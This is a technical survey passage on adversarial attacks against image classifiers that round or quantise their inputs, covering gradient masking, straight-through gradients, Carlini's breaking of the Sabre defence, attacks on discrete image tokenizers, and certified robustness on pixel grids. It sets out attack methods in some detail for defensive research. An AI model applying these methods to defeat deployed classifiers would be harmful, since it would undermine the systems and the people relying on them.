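The original results showed signs that the gradient attacks were weaker than they should have been. On networks with ordinary training, the seven-step attack left an accuracy of 50.5%, slightly more than the 48.5% left by a single-step attack. Adversarial images made for a different network, without any gradients from the adversarially trained model, reduced that model's accuracy to 68%. An attack with full access to the model should have reduced it at least as much.

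### When the approximation is poor

The straight-through gradient relies on $T(x)$ being close to $x$. The rounding error can reach half the distance between levels, or 0.002 with 256 levels, 0.07 with eight and 0.5 with two.

Rounding to two levels causes two problems for a straight-through attack. A pixel near 0 gets a gradient even if the budget is too small to move it past 0.5, so an L2 attack uses part of its budget on changes that rounding erases. And when a pixel does cross 0.5, the value the network receives changes by 1, but the gradient describes only the effect of very small changes. The full change may even have the opposite effect to the one the gradient predicts. A failed straight-through attack is therefore weaker evidence of robustness with two levels than with 32.

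In a spiking neural network, units in the inner layers have hard thresholds. Each unit either emits a pulse or stays silent, so its output is also a step function. *Attacking the Spike* (2022) compares seven smooth substitutes for the step, used only in the backward pass. The choice of substitute strongly affected the attack's success rate, and the worst one varied between experiments. An evaluator who tries only one may overestimate the model's robustness.

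Taking gradients from a separate full-precision network is not reliable either. *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (2019) compares full-precision networks with networks that calculate using only a few bits. The input gradients of the two kinds were nearly perpendicular to each other, most of all when the low-bit network was fully binary. This rounding happens inside the network, so the result does not carry over directly to a model that rounds only its input.

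### The Sabre defence

Sabre is a defence that filters noise from an input before passing it to an adversarially trained network. Diallo and Patras presented it at a leading security conference in 2024 and reported that, on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, it cut the success rate of the best attacks from 29% to 11%. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, broke four successive versions of the code, each time by changing one line. Rounding was the problem in the second and third versions.

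The first version did not round. Its filter was differentiable, but the evaluation code still replaced the filter's gradient with a straight-through one, which treats the filter as the identity function. The replacement was much less useful than the real gradient, presumably because the filter changes images too much for that approximation to work. Once Carlini removed the replacement, accuracy on MNIST fell below 5%, and then to 0% when he raised the number of attack iterations from 7 to 100. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 also fell to 0%.

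Sabre's developers responded by adding a rounding step that their paper had not described. It set MNIST pixels to 0 or 1 and rounded CIFAR-10 pixels to one decimal place. To keep the model differentiable, they wrote their own rounding function. Apart from a slight shift in the thresholds, the code computes

$$r(u) = \mathrm{round}(u) - e\,u,$$

where $e$ is a small positive constant. The first term is flat almost everywhere, so the slope is $-e$. The function does have a gradient, but it points the wrong way. PGD uses only the sign, so even a tiny negative slope sends every pixel in the wrong direction at full speed. Carlini describes it as the most extreme gradient masking he had ever seen.

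This time a straight-through gradient was the right fix. With it, Carlini's attack succeeded on 100% of CIFAR-10 images, though he had trained that model himself with the published code because the developers had not supplied one. On MNIST the attack succeeded on only 21% of images, but this rose to 100% when he rounded the pixels to one decimal place instead of to 0 or 1, so the resistance came from having only two levels. Some of that resistance was real, since most MNIST pixels are so close to 0 or 1 that a budget of 0.3 cannot push them past 0.5. But the result does not prove that the other 79% of images were safe, because straight-through gradients are least reliable with two levels. Carlini also notes that a 2017 study of two-level rounding without Sabre reported an attack success rate of 13%. He concludes that Sabre made the rounding less effective, but a weaker attack in the older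 study could also explain the difference.

The third version, from late May 2024, rounded the input of the filter's denoising network to eight levels, this time with no attempt at a smooth gradient. The gradient was exactly zero, so PGD made no progress and the model appeared to be 90% accurate under attack on CIFAR-10. Carlini switched off the rounding during the attack and restored it for the final test. Accuracy fell to 0%, now on the developers' own trained model. His attack ignored the rounding in the forward pass as well as the backward pass, a shortcut that had worked poorly against thermometer encoding. With eight levels, the unrounded model was evidently close enough to the rounded one for the attack to work on both.

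About a week later, the developers released a fourth version without rounding. The supplied PGD attack now raised accuracy to 100%. When Carlini reversed the direction of its steps, accuracy dropped to 4%, worse than random guessing among ten classes. He does not establish why the gradients pointed backwards. The developers had earlier said that the rounding was necessary and that they had left it out of the first release by mistake. They now said that the version without it matched their original experiments.

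The Sabre paper reported about 93% accuracy with a budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn any image a uniform grey, so no model should do better than guessing. Replying to an advance copy of Carlini's criticisms, Sabre's developers accepted this in theory but said that no attack is guaranteed to find such changes. This defends the measured score but not the model's robustness, because the grey image is within the budget whether or not PGD finds it. They also said that attacks designed specifically against Sabre were outside the paper's scope.

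### Discrete image tokenizers

Some recent systems that process both images and text contain a learned form of rounding. A discrete image tokenizer uses a neural encoder to turn an image into a list of vectors, then replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a fixed codebook. The rest of the system works with these entries, called tokens. The replacement step, called quantisation, also has a zero gradient almost everywhere, because a small change to a vector usually leaves its nearest entry unchanged.

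In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026) used straight-through gradients to get past this problem. A standard suite of strong attacks with an L-infinity budget of 2/255 cut the ImageNet accuracy of a classifier built on the UniTok tokenizer from 67.3% to 0%, so the tokenizer's codebook gave no visible protection.

They also designed a cheaper attack that needs no labels and no access to the rest of the system. It pushes the encoder's vectors as far as possible from those of the original image. The distance can use the vectors before or after quantisation, for either image, which gives four possible losses. Bhagwatkar and colleagues compared them on a smaller and a larger model, both of which read images through a tokenizer. These are the accuracies that remained on the smaller one, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack:

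| Attacked image measured | Original image measured | Budget 2/255 | Budget 4/255 | Budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before quantisation | before quantisation | 70.7% | 37.8% | 16.1% |
| before quantisation | after quantisation | 70.6% | 39.7% | 17.0% |
| after quantisation | before quantisation | 76.3% | 50.5% | 20.7% |
| after quantisation | after quantisation | 76.1% | 50.2% | 21.7% |

Measuring both images before quantisation worked best in nearly every test. Most of the benefit comes from measuring the attacked image this way, as the small gap between the first two rows shows. A distance measured after quantisation stays the same while a vector moves towards the edge of its codebook entry's region, so the loss reflects that progress only when the distance is measured before quantisation.

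Bhagwatkar and colleagues explain the result slightly differently. Their optimiser, a version of PGD that adapts its step size, keeps the point with the highest loss. They argue that only this selection differs between the four losses, because the straight-through gradients are the same. But the search direction can differ too, because the gradient of a distance points along the difference between the two vectors, and quantisation changes that difference. The comparison does not separate the effect of selection from the effect of search direction.

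An attack can change almost all of an image's tokens without causing an error. Bhagwatkar and colleagues' failed attacks changed about 125 of an image's 128 tokens with a budget of 4/255. Loughzali, Vaida and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers*, tested this with two attacks on medical scans. The first attack's objective stops rewarding movement of a vector once its token has changed, while the second's continues to reward it. On MedITok, a tokenizer trained on medical images, both attacks changed about 99% of the tokens with a budget equal to one pixel step. The AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random diseased image above a random healthy one, was 0.92 without an attack, 0.87 under the first attack and 0.24 under the second, which moved the vectors about twice as far. Neighbouring codebook entries probably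 represent similar image content, so switching between them does little harm.

Gradient masking reappeared in the defences. Loughzali and colleagues fine-tuned the encoder, the decoder that turns tokens back into an image, or both. Classifiers that read the decoded images then reached an AUC of at least 0.86 under attack. Under a straight-through attack on the defended system, the AUC fell to about zero for three of the four tokenizers. The fourth, which rounds each coordinate to fixed levels instead of using a learned codebook, kept an AUC between 0.01 and 0.78 on two of the three datasets. The researchers conclude that the gains came from masked gradients. However, the straight-through attack also used the classifier's loss, and the encoder had trained only against the label-free attack, so the change of objective may explain part of the fall.

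Fine-tuning worked better for Bhagwatkar and colleagues. One of their versions of UniTok kept 40.3% accuracy on ImageNet under the straight-through attacks that had reduced the original's accuracy to zero, though accuracy on clean images fell from 67.3% to 58.3%. They trained on the full ImageNet training set and computed new attacks against the current encoder at every step, while Loughzali and colleagues trained on 128 images with attacks computed in advance. The models and tests differ too much for a firm comparison, but the failure of Loughzali and colleagues' fine-tuning resembles that of thermometer encoding, where the network had also learned to resist an attack that was too weak.

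## When does a coarse grid make a model truly robust?

Straight-through attacks removed most of the apparent protection of rounding defences, but Sabre's remaining resistance on MNIST suggests that some of it was real. Rounding gives real protection when every allowed change leaves the network with the same input, or with inputs that it still classifies correctly. This depends mostly on where the clean values lie relative to the rounding thresholds.

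### The half-step rule

Suppose a model rounds each feature to the nearest multiple of $s$, and the clean input $x$ is already on that grid. If the attacker changes every feature by less than $s/2$, the original value is still the nearest grid value everywhere, so

$$|u_i| < \frac{s}{2}\ \text{ for all } i \quad\Rightarrow\quad T(x+u) = x \quad\Rightarrow\quad F(T(x+u)) = F(x).$$

The network receives exactly the clean input, so no attack can change its output, however the attacker computed $u$. Accuracy under attack therefore equals clean accuracy for any network $F$, even a very fragile one.

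The rule also limits L2 attacks. An attacker has to move at least one feature by half a step to change what the network receives, so an L2 budget below $s/2$ is harmless. Moving $m$ features across their thresholds requires an L2 perturbation of at least $(s/2)\sqrt{m}$, so a budget of $\rho$ can change at most $(2\rho/s)^2$ features. The rule gives no protection against L0 attacks, because the L0 norm does not limit how far a feature moves.

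For inputs made of bits, $s = 1$ and the limit is 0.5, which is where the accuracy of the rounded classifiers in *Quantum Parity Representations* dropped. Their accuracy stayed flat at smaller budgets because rounding undoes such small changes, as it would for any classifier behind the same rounding. The paper also converts sentences into bits, starting from 768 real numbers per sentence. The rule does not cover changes to those numbers, because they are not on a grid.

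### Values near a threshold

Photographs have the same problem when a model rounds them to a few levels. Their pixels lie on the 256-value grid of the file format, but most of them fall between the model's own levels, and some are right next to a threshold. With eight levels between 0 and 1, there are seven thresholds. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can push a pixel across a threshold from up to 8/255 away on either side, so if pixel values are spread uniformly, the share that can change level is

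$$7 \times 2 \times \frac{8}{255} \approx 44\%.$$

Each of these pixels then jumps by a full 1/7, about 4.6 times the budget. The same calculation for other numbers of levels, $k$, gives:

| Levels | Half a step, in 8-bit pixel values | Pixels that can change level at a budget of 8/255 | Size of the jump, relative to the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 127.5 | 6% | 32 times |
| 8 | 18.2 | 44% | 4.6 times |
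| 16 | 8.5 | 94% | 2.1 times |
| 32 | 4.1 | 100% | 1.03 times |

Coarser rounding lets an attacker change fewer pixels but makes each change larger. If the pixel values are uniformly spread, the two effects cancel exactly on average. For example, if an attacker with a budget of 8 tries to raise every pixel on a grid with eight levels, 22% of the pixels are close enough to a threshold to cross it, and each of those rises by 36.4. The average rise is 8, the same as without rounding. This holds for any number of levels as long as the budget is at most half a step. On a linear model, then, rounding uniformly spread pixels does not weaken an L-infinity attack on average. Rounding helps only if the pixels cluster near the levels, and it makes the attack stronger if they cluster near the thresholds.

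Lin, Gan and Han (2019), in *Defensive Quantization*, measured this amplification inside a network. They attacked 128 CIFAR-10 images with L-infinity budgets from 1 to 8 pixel values and compared the first layer's outputs for clean and attacked images, with and without rounding to 3 bits. Rounding brought the two closer at small budgets but pushed them further apart once the budget exceeded about 3. The difference also grew from layer to layer. A network that rounded its internal values to 4 bits had almost the same clean accuracy as the full-precision version (93.9% against 94.8%), but its accuracy under FGSM with a budget of 8 was 19.0%, against 39.3% for the full-precision version.

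Lin and colleagues then trained networks with a penalty that stops each layer from enlarging differences between its inputs. With the strongest penalty, a 5-bit network kept 51.8% accuracy under FGSM, and the full-precision version kept 49.1%. Rounding now helped slightly instead of hurting, although most of the improvement over 39.3% came from the penalty. FGSM is a weak attack, so the absolute figures are probably too high.

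### Bit-depth reduction as a defence

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, proposed reducing the bit depth of images to limit the changes available to attackers. They attacked ordinary networks, then rounded the resulting images and classified them again. On MNIST, rounding to two levels raised accuracy from 0% to 100% against an L-infinity version of the Carlini–Wagner attack and from 9% to 87% against BIM, while accuracy on clean images hardly changed. MNIST suits the method because few of its pixels start near the rounding threshold. Accuracy stayed at 0% against the L0 version of the Carlini–Wagner attack, which changes a few pixels by nearly their full range.

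These attackers did not know about the rounding. Xu and colleagues warned that an attacker who knew about it could exploit it, and they did not recommend rounding as the only defence. In their example, the attacker sets every pixel to 0.49 or 0.51. People see a plain grey square, but after rounding, the network receives whatever black-and-white picture the attacker chose. Xu and colleagues instead proposed using the rounded image to detect attacks, by flagging any input for which the network's outputs with and without rounding differ too much.

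He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested attackers who know about the rounding. Their attack ran an ordinary optimiser from several random starting points, rounded the image after every iteration, and kept the closest image that still fooled the network once rounded. It succeeded on nearly every image at every bit depth, and later beat the combined detector too. But rounding did make the attack more expensive:

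| Images | Levels | Average L2 distortion with rounding | Without rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2 | 3.86 | 1.38 |
| MNIST | 4 | 1.69 | 1.38 |
| MNIST | 8 | 1.43 | 1.38 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 0.945 | 0.214 |

On MNIST, attacks needed no extra distortion with 16 or more levels. By the half-step rule, a distortion of 3.86 is enough to push about 60 purely black or white pixels across the threshold, so the attacks on two-level images made substantial changes. The table may still overstate the protection, because He and colleagues checked whether each image still fooled the model after rounding but did not steer the optimiser towards images that would, and a better search might have found some closer to the originals.

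### Rounding under a stronger attack

Chen and colleagues ran a broader test, using the soft-assignment attack described earlier against rounded models and PGD against unrounded ones. For each number of levels, they first put the rounding in front of an existing network, then retrained the network on rounded images. All budgets are L-infinity, and "under attack" means the accuracy that remained:

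| Images, training and budget | Levels | Clean | Under attack | Clean, retrained | Under attack, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary, 0.3 | no rounding | 99.2% | 0% | | |
| | 2 | 98.8% | 75.4% | 99.1% | 80.9% |
| MNIST, adversarial, 0.3 | no rounding | 98.4% | 92.7% | | |
| | 2 | 98.2% | 97.3% | 98.5% | 92.9% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary, 2/255 | no rounding | 95.0% | 4.2% | | |
| | 8 | 83.7% | 9.1% | 92.3% | 28.1% |
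| | 2 | 38.3% | 18.1% | 80.4% | 46.4% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial, 8/255 | no rounding | 87.3% | 45.5% | | |
| | 8 | 86.5% | 46.8% | 87.2% | 46.9% |
| | 2 | 74.6% | 34.3% | 78.4% | 38.3% |

On MNIST, rounding pixels to two levels raised an ordinary network's accuracy under attack from 0% to 75%, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, rounding to eight levels raised accuracy under attack by only five points and lowered clean accuracy by eleven. The small gain roughly matches the calculation for uniformly spread pixels. At a budget of 2/255, an attack can move about 11% of such pixels to a different level, but each of those pixels then changes by 18 times the budget.

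Retraining made rounding look much better on CIFAR-10. With eight levels, accuracy under attack rose to 28% and clean accuracy recovered to 92%. With two levels, accuracy under attack reached 46%. Some of the weakness in the first test evidently came from testing the network on images unlike those it was trained on. Even so, adversarial training without rounding gave about the same accuracy under attack at four times the budget, and higher clean accuracy.

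Rounding to two levels lowered the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under attack from 45.5% to 34.3%. Its clean accuracy fell by a similar amount, so the loss of image detail could explain most of the drop. Retraining recovered only four points of accuracy under attack. Rounding to two levels doesn't always help on simple greyscale images either. On Fashion-MNIST, which has small pictures of clothes instead of digits, it lowered the adversarially trained network's accuracy under attack from 71.5% to 66.5%.

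Gradient attacks are least reliable with two levels, so the 75-point gain on MNIST does not prove that 75% of the images were safe.

### Choosing levels to suit the data

Evenly spaced levels don't reflect how pixel colours are distributed, so Chen and colleagues tried codebooks, which are sets of colours chosen from the training images. The model replaces each pixel with the nearest colour in the codebook. A good codebook's colours must be far enough apart that an attacker cannot push a pixel from one to another, and they must preserve enough of the image for a classifier to work. The researchers call these conditions separability and representativity.

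The main algorithm builds a codebook of $k$ colours by repeatedly taking the most common colour in the training images and deleting every pixel within a distance $r$ of it. On CIFAR-10, a 500-colour codebook is close in size to a grid with eight even levels per colour channel, which allows 512 colours. With an ordinary network, both gave 9% accuracy under attack, but clean accuracy was 91% with the codebook and 84% with the grid. After retraining, accuracy under attack was 20% with the codebook and 28% with the grid. A standard clustering method gave similar results to the codebook algorithm.

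Chen and colleagues also proved that codebooks work in an idealised setting. They assume that each image starts as a pattern made only of $k$ true colours, which are all at least $\Gamma$ from each other and equally common on average. Random noise then shifts each pixel by at most $\Gamma/8$, with large shifts much rarer than small ones. The theorem uses a quantity $\nu$, which depends on the noise's spread $\sigma$ and is close to $\sigma\sqrt{\log k}$ when there is plenty of training data. If $\Gamma > 16\nu$ and $r = 2\nu$, then with high probability the algorithm finds a codebook in which every colour is within $\nu$ of a true one.

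An attacked pixel can then differ from its codebook colour by at most $\Gamma/8$ from noise, $\varepsilon$ from the attack and $\nu$ from the error in the codebook. The model still chooses the right colour if

$$\frac{\Gamma}{8} + \varepsilon + \nu < \frac{\Gamma}{2},$$

because every other codebook colour is then more than $\Gamma/2$ away. Since $\Gamma > 16\nu$, this is true for every budget up to $5\nu$, the limit in the theorem. Without noise or codebook error the condition becomes $\varepsilon < \Gamma/2$, which is the half-step rule again.

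Within that budget, the attacker cannot affect what the network receives. The network still has to classify patterns whose true colours have each shifted by up to $\nu$, and the theorem guarantees only the accuracy that the network has under the worst such shift. Chen and colleagues describe this as a fivefold boost in robustness, from $\nu$ to $5\nu$, but the two numbers refer to different kinds of change. The attacker can alter each pixel separately, while the codebook error shifts a given colour the same way everywhere.

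Photographs do not meet the separation assumption. The CIFAR-10 training images contain about 4 million distinct colours, and Chen and colleagues found no clear clusters among them. Their algorithm picked colours along the line from black through grey to white, and these represent strongly coloured pixels poorly.

They argue that choosing a different codebook would not solve the problem. Suppose images have a single pixel, and the range from 0 to 1 is divided into many narrow intervals that alternate between two classes. If the codebook has few values, each one stands for intervals of both classes, so the model makes mistakes even without an attack. If it has enough values to tell the intervals apart, neighbouring values are so close that an attacker can easily move between them. In their view, ordinary networks behave similarly, and almost every image is close to one that the network misclassifies.

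This argument explains why rounding does little for an existing fragile network, but it is informal and applies less well to retrained networks, whose decision boundaries can adapt to the rounding. Retraining helped, but it also had limits. When Chen and colleagues adversarially retrained a CIFAR-10 network with 50 colours, accuracy under attack reached nearly 100% on the training images but no more than 50% on the test images.

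### A certificate for rounded digits

A model that rounds its input sometimes allows an exhaustive check of everything an attacker could make the network receive. For each pixel, Chen and colleagues list every codebook colour that the pixel could become after an allowed change. If $c^*$ is the colour nearest to the clean pixel $x_i$, these are the colours $c$ for which

$$\|x_i - c\| < \|x_i - c^*\| + 2\varepsilon.$$

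The factor of 2 appears because a single change can move the pixel $\varepsilon$ further from $c^*$ and $\varepsilon$ closer to $c$. The check then runs the network on every combination of the listed colours. If it classifies them all correctly, no attack within the budget can succeed. With two colours and $m$ pixels that could take either one, there are $2^m$ images to check, so the researchers gave up on a digit when this number exceeded a limit of between $2^{25}$ and $2^{30}$.

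They applied this to all 10,000 MNIST test images with two codebook values and, judging by the clean accuracy of 98.1%, the adversarially trained network:

| L-infinity budget | Proved safe | Some combination gives a wrong answer | Too many combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 97.43% | 2.14% | 0.43% |
| 0.10 | 96.43% | 2.27% | 1.30% |
| 0.15 | 69.01% | 1.81% | 29.18% |
| 0.20 | 24.96% | 0.66% | 74.38% |
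| 0.30 | 4.31% | 0.02% | 95.67% |

For greyscale pixels and two values, the attacker can reach every combination on the list, because an L-infinity budget lets each pixel move independently. The third column therefore contains real failures, and the true robust accuracy at a budget of 0.1 must lie between 96.4% and 97.7%, so almost all of that accuracy is genuine robustness. At a budget of 0.3, the true robust accuracy could be anywhere between the 4.3% that the check proves and the 97.2% that the model kept under the strongest attack the researchers ran.

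The certificate stops working as the budget grows because more pixels can cross the threshold. Chen and colleagues estimate that about 47 of the 784 pixels in a typical MNIST digit can change value, which gives $2^{47}$ combinations, or about 140 trillion. For a typical CIFAR-10 image and a codebook of 300 colours, they estimate $300^{276}$ combinations.

### Adding noise before rounding

Randomised discretisation adds random noise before rounding to make thresholds less useful to an attacker. Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Defending against Whitebox Adversarial Attacks via Randomized Discretization*, choose a small codebook of colours from a noisy sample of each image's own pixels, add fresh noise to every pixel, and replace it with the nearest codebook colour. Pixels close to a codebook colour nearly always take that colour. For pixels near a threshold, the outcome is random, and an attacker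 can only change the odds. For example, with noise of standard deviation 32, moving a greyscale pixel up by 4 from a fixed threshold raises its chance of landing on the higher side from 50% to 55%, whereas without noise the same move would guarantee it.

Attackers can average out such noise because, as Athalye and colleagues note, the gradient of an average output is the average of the gradients. Zhang and Liang averaged 100 of them at each of 10 PGD iterations, using a smooth version of the rounding. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with budgets in 8-bit pixel values, these accuracies remained:

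| Defence | Budget 1 | Budget 2 | Budget 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 16.0% | 6.0% | 2.3% |
| rounding to four levels | 20.4% | 8.7% | 3.4% |
| noise only | 57.3% | 29.9% | 11.4% |
| noise and rounding | 56.0% | 46.0% | 29.4% |

Most of the defence's benefit came from the noise at the smallest perturbation budget, and rounding added a substantial gain at the larger ones. When Zhang and Liang removed the noise but kept the image-specific codebook, accuracy was very low. On MNIST, the defence made a network that already had adversarial training perform worse.

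They also derived a certificate. It bounds the KL divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are, between the processed versions of the clean and attacked images. If the network gives the right label with a probability that exceeds the most likely wrong one by $m$, a majority vote over many runs stays correct as long as the divergence is below $m^2/2$, which is at most 0.5. For noise alone, the bound on the divergence is

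$$\frac{d\,\varepsilon^2}{2\sigma^2},$$

where $d$ is the number of colour values in the image. A photograph of 299 by 299 pixels has $d = 268{,}203$, so with $\sigma = 32$ and a budget of 1 the bound is 131, far too large to prove anything. Rounding cut the bound to about a third, and the certificate became useful only for budgets below about 0.1 pixel values. No attacker who has to submit an ordinary image file can make a change that small.

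Later tests in *Adversarial Defenses via Vector Quantization* (Dong and Mao, 2023) were less favourable. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8, the defence's accuracy fell to 19.8% with 10 colours per image, 3.8% with 20 and 2.2% with 25. Adversarially trained networks in the same comparison had accuracies between 47% and 59%. The noise in these tests had a standard deviation of only 4, compared with the 32 that Zhang and Liang used on photographs. More noise might have improved accuracy under attack, but would probably have lowered clean accuracy.

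Dong and Mao propose rounding whole patches of pixels instead of single ones, and report up to 68% accuracy at the same budget. But they attacked their versions only with PGD, and do not explain how they computed gradients through the rounding. Given the history of such defences, that score needs to be tested with stronger attacks before anyone treats it as evidence of robustness.

Rounding can also improve robustness when it is used only during training. *Towards Achieving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Feature Consistency Across Bit Planes* (Addepalli, B.S. and colleagues, 2020) trained networks to give similar outputs for an image and a coarsely rounded copy, with noise added before rounding to soften the effect of the thresholds. The trained network takes ordinary images as input, so no rounding step blocks its gradients. On CIFAR-10 it kept 34.4% accuracy under 1,000 iterations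 of PGD with a budget of 8/255, compared with 0% after ordinary training and 47.0% after adversarial training. Repeating a shorter attack from 1,000 random starting points lowered its accuracy by less than one percentage point. But a network trained with plain random noise instead of rounding still kept 31.9%, so most of the gain did not depend on a grid.

### The same budget in different units

Because of the half-step rule, a budget must be stated in steps. A budget of 0.3 is less than half a step for an input of 0s and 1s, but about 76 steps for image pixels scaled to run from 0 to 1. A budget for packet counts can be even more misleading, because developers often rescale such features before training. If they divide a count by a standard deviation of 20, one packet becomes 0.05, and a budget of 0.3 lets the attacker add or remove six packets.

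A guarantee below half a step also says nothing about what happens when the attacker can afford a whole one. The classifiers in *Quantum Parity Representations* are an extreme case. They combine features of the form

$$f_S(b) = (-1)^{\sum_{i\in S} b_i},$$

each of which is 1 if an even number of the selected bits are 1, and −1 otherwise. With rounding, an attacker can change every bit by 0.49 at once without affecting any of these features. Flipping just one bit completely reverses every feature that includes it.

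## How can robustness on a grid be proved?

Once an attacker can afford whole steps, the half-step rule no longer helps, and a proof has to cover every admissible input. If there are few enough of them, the evaluator can run the model on each one. Ten whole-number features that can each stay put or move one step up or down give $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ inputs. If an attacker can flip up to three of 100 binary features, the number of changed inputs is

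$$\binom{100}{1}+\binom{100}{2}+\binom{100}{3}=100+4{,}950+161{,}700=166{,}750.$$

A model that classifies all of these correctly is robust for that input and budget, and any that it misclassifies is a valid adversarial example, so the measured score equals the true one.

The number of possible inputs grows very quickly. Flipping up to ten of 100 features allows about 19 trillion inputs. Moving each of the 3,072 values in a small colour image by at most one step allows $3^{3072}$ images, a number with 1,466 digits. The count also depends on the norm. Changing one value of that image by any amount gives only 783,360 images, which a computer can check, but changing two gives about 307 billion more.

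### Rounding inputs so that a computer can check them all

A developer can make a full check possible by adding a rounding step to the model. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, did this for networks modelled on ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. Each network reads a distance, two angles and two speeds, and imitates a large lookup table of recommended manoeuvres. Jia and Rinard round every measurement to the nearest value in the table, which has 32 distances, 41 values for each angle and four for each speed. The network can then receive only

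$$32 \times 41 \times 41 \times 4 \times 4 = 860{,}672$$

different inputs. Running the larger of their two networks on all of them took 0.87 seconds on one processor core, and the results settle any safety property that links the network's inputs to its outputs.

One such property requires the network to advise "strong left" when an intruder is nearby, even if the previous advice was "weak right". ReluVal, a verifier that analyses the network's internal calculations over real-valued inputs, took 171 seconds to check this property. Jia and Rinard's check took 0.002 seconds, because only 60 grid points satisfy the property's conditions. Their check also runs the same code as the aircraft would, so it avoids the small arithmetic differences that can make a verifier's result wrong.

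The evaluator has to check every grid point that an allowed input can round to, including any outside the property's limits. The 60 points appear to leave some of these out. The property covers intruder angles from −0.4 to −0.14 radians, but angles just above −0.4 round to −0.47, and including them would add at least 30 points. The full run over all 860,672 inputs does include them.

The two methods also verify different models, since ReluVal analysed the network without rounding. With 41 values per angle, neighbouring values are nine degrees apart, and the rounded network loses finer detail. Jia and Rinard consider this acceptable because rounding to the nearest table entry had worked well in earlier simulations. They recommend the method only for models with few inputs. Even with two levels per pixel, a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit has $2^{784}$ possible versions, so Chen and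 colleagues' certificate lists only the ones an attacker can reach.

### Proofs and counterexamples over real numbers

Most verifiers treat inputs as real numbers. If such a verifier proves that a model is correct everywhere within the budget, the proof also covers the grid, because it applies to every grid point within the budget. A counterexample may not carry over, because it may lie between grid points. In the linear example with 100 features and an L2 budget just over 3, the verifier would correctly report that moving every feature by slightly more than 0.3 fools the model, though no grid point within the budget does.

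A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or a counterexample. Bu and colleagues point out that several verifiers with this property lose it when the question is about integer images. They also converted the counterexamples from verification tools into valid images of handwritten digits:

| Tool | Test images | Counterexamples before conversion | After conversion |
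|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify | 100 | 42% | 0% |
| Planet | 20 | 100% | 46% |
| DeepGo | 1,000, all made from one image | 25.4% | 25.2% |
| DLV | 20 | 90% | 90% |
| SafeCV | 100 | 100% | 100% |

DLV and SafeCV lost no examples in conversion because they choose changes that survive it. All 42 of MIPVerify's counterexamples failed after conversion, but with so few, a true survival rate of up to about 7% is still plausible. The Planet figure is odd because 46% of 20 images is not a whole number.

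The MIPVerify result, like a failed attack, does not show that the 42 images are safe, because each conversion tested only one admissible point. A verifier could then split the region into smaller boxes until it has proved each box safe or reduced it to a single grid point, which it can test directly. This process always ends on a finite grid, but in the worst case it takes as long as checking every point.

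An L-infinity budget can also be rounded down to a whole number of steps. The usual budget for handwritten digits is 76.5 steps, but pixels in a valid image can only change by whole steps, so a proof for 76 steps is enough, and the smaller box never makes the proof harder.

### An exact vote for whole-number inputs

In smoothing, the model classifies many altered copies of an input and returns the most common answer. The proof shows that a small change to the input can affect only some of the votes, and it does not require analysing the network. The guarantee therefore applies to the voting system, not to the original network on its own.

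Such votes usually rely on random samples. *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness* (Levine and Feizi, 2021) uses the pixel grid to replace the sample with a complete count. Its certificate limits the L1 norm, which is the sum of the sizes of all the changes. For whole-number pixels, this is the total number of steps.

To make an altered copy, they split each pixel's range at some point $s_i$ and replace the pixel with the midpoint of the part it falls in. In steps, with pixel values from 0 to 255, the replacement is

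$$\tilde{x}_i=\begin{cases} s_i/2 & \text{if } x_i<s_i<255,\\ (s_i+255)/2 & \text{if } x_i>s_i,\\ 127.5 & \text{if } s_i>255.\end{cases}$$

The split can take $N$ positions, 0.5, 1.5 and so on up to $N-0.5$. Positions above 255 hide the pixel's value completely, so a larger $N$ means more noise. The splits of different pixels are linked:

$$s_i=(b+v_i)\bmod N.$$

The offsets $v_i$ are whole numbers that stay fixed after training, and $b$ runs through all $N$ positions. This produces exactly $N$ copies of the image, and across them each pixel's split takes every position once.

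Suppose an attacker raises one pixel from 100 to 101. Its replacement changes only when the split is at 100.5, which happens in exactly one of the $N$ copies. A total change of $D$ steps can therefore alter at most $D$ copies. Each altered copy can at worst take a vote from the leading class and give it to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. If the two classes have $V_A$ and $V_B$ votes, the answer cannot change as long as

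$$\|\delta\|_1 < \frac{V_A-V_B}{2}.$$

With 2,400 votes against 300, for example, the image is safe against any change of up to 1,049 steps in total.

If the splits were independent, counting every case would require $N^{3072}$ copies of a small colour image. Linking the splits works because the proof depends only on how often each pixel's replacement changes. Linking fails for ordinary additive noise, as Levine and Feizi show with a classifier that depends on the difference between two features. Adding the same noise to both leaves the difference unchanged, so moving the input from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.6, 0.4) can change the vote from 100% to 0%.

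On CIFAR-10, their method proved 36% of test images safe at an L1 radius of 4, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1. The best earlier method reached 27%, using 100,000 random copies per image and a guarantee that held with 99.9% probability. At the highest noise level, which produced the 36% result, the new method needed only about 3,091 copies and took 0.41 seconds per image, compared with 13.44 seconds for the earlier method. However, the noise reduced accuracy on clean images to 55%.

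A radius of 4 is 1,020 pixel steps. That covers any change to four colour values, or one step in each of 1,020 values, but not one step in all 3,072 values, which totals 3,072 steps. Even a unanimous vote among 3,091 copies certifies only about 1,545 steps. One-step changes to every value can fool ordinary networks, and this certificate doesn't cover them at any noise level that Levine and Feizi tested.

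### Certificates for flipped bits

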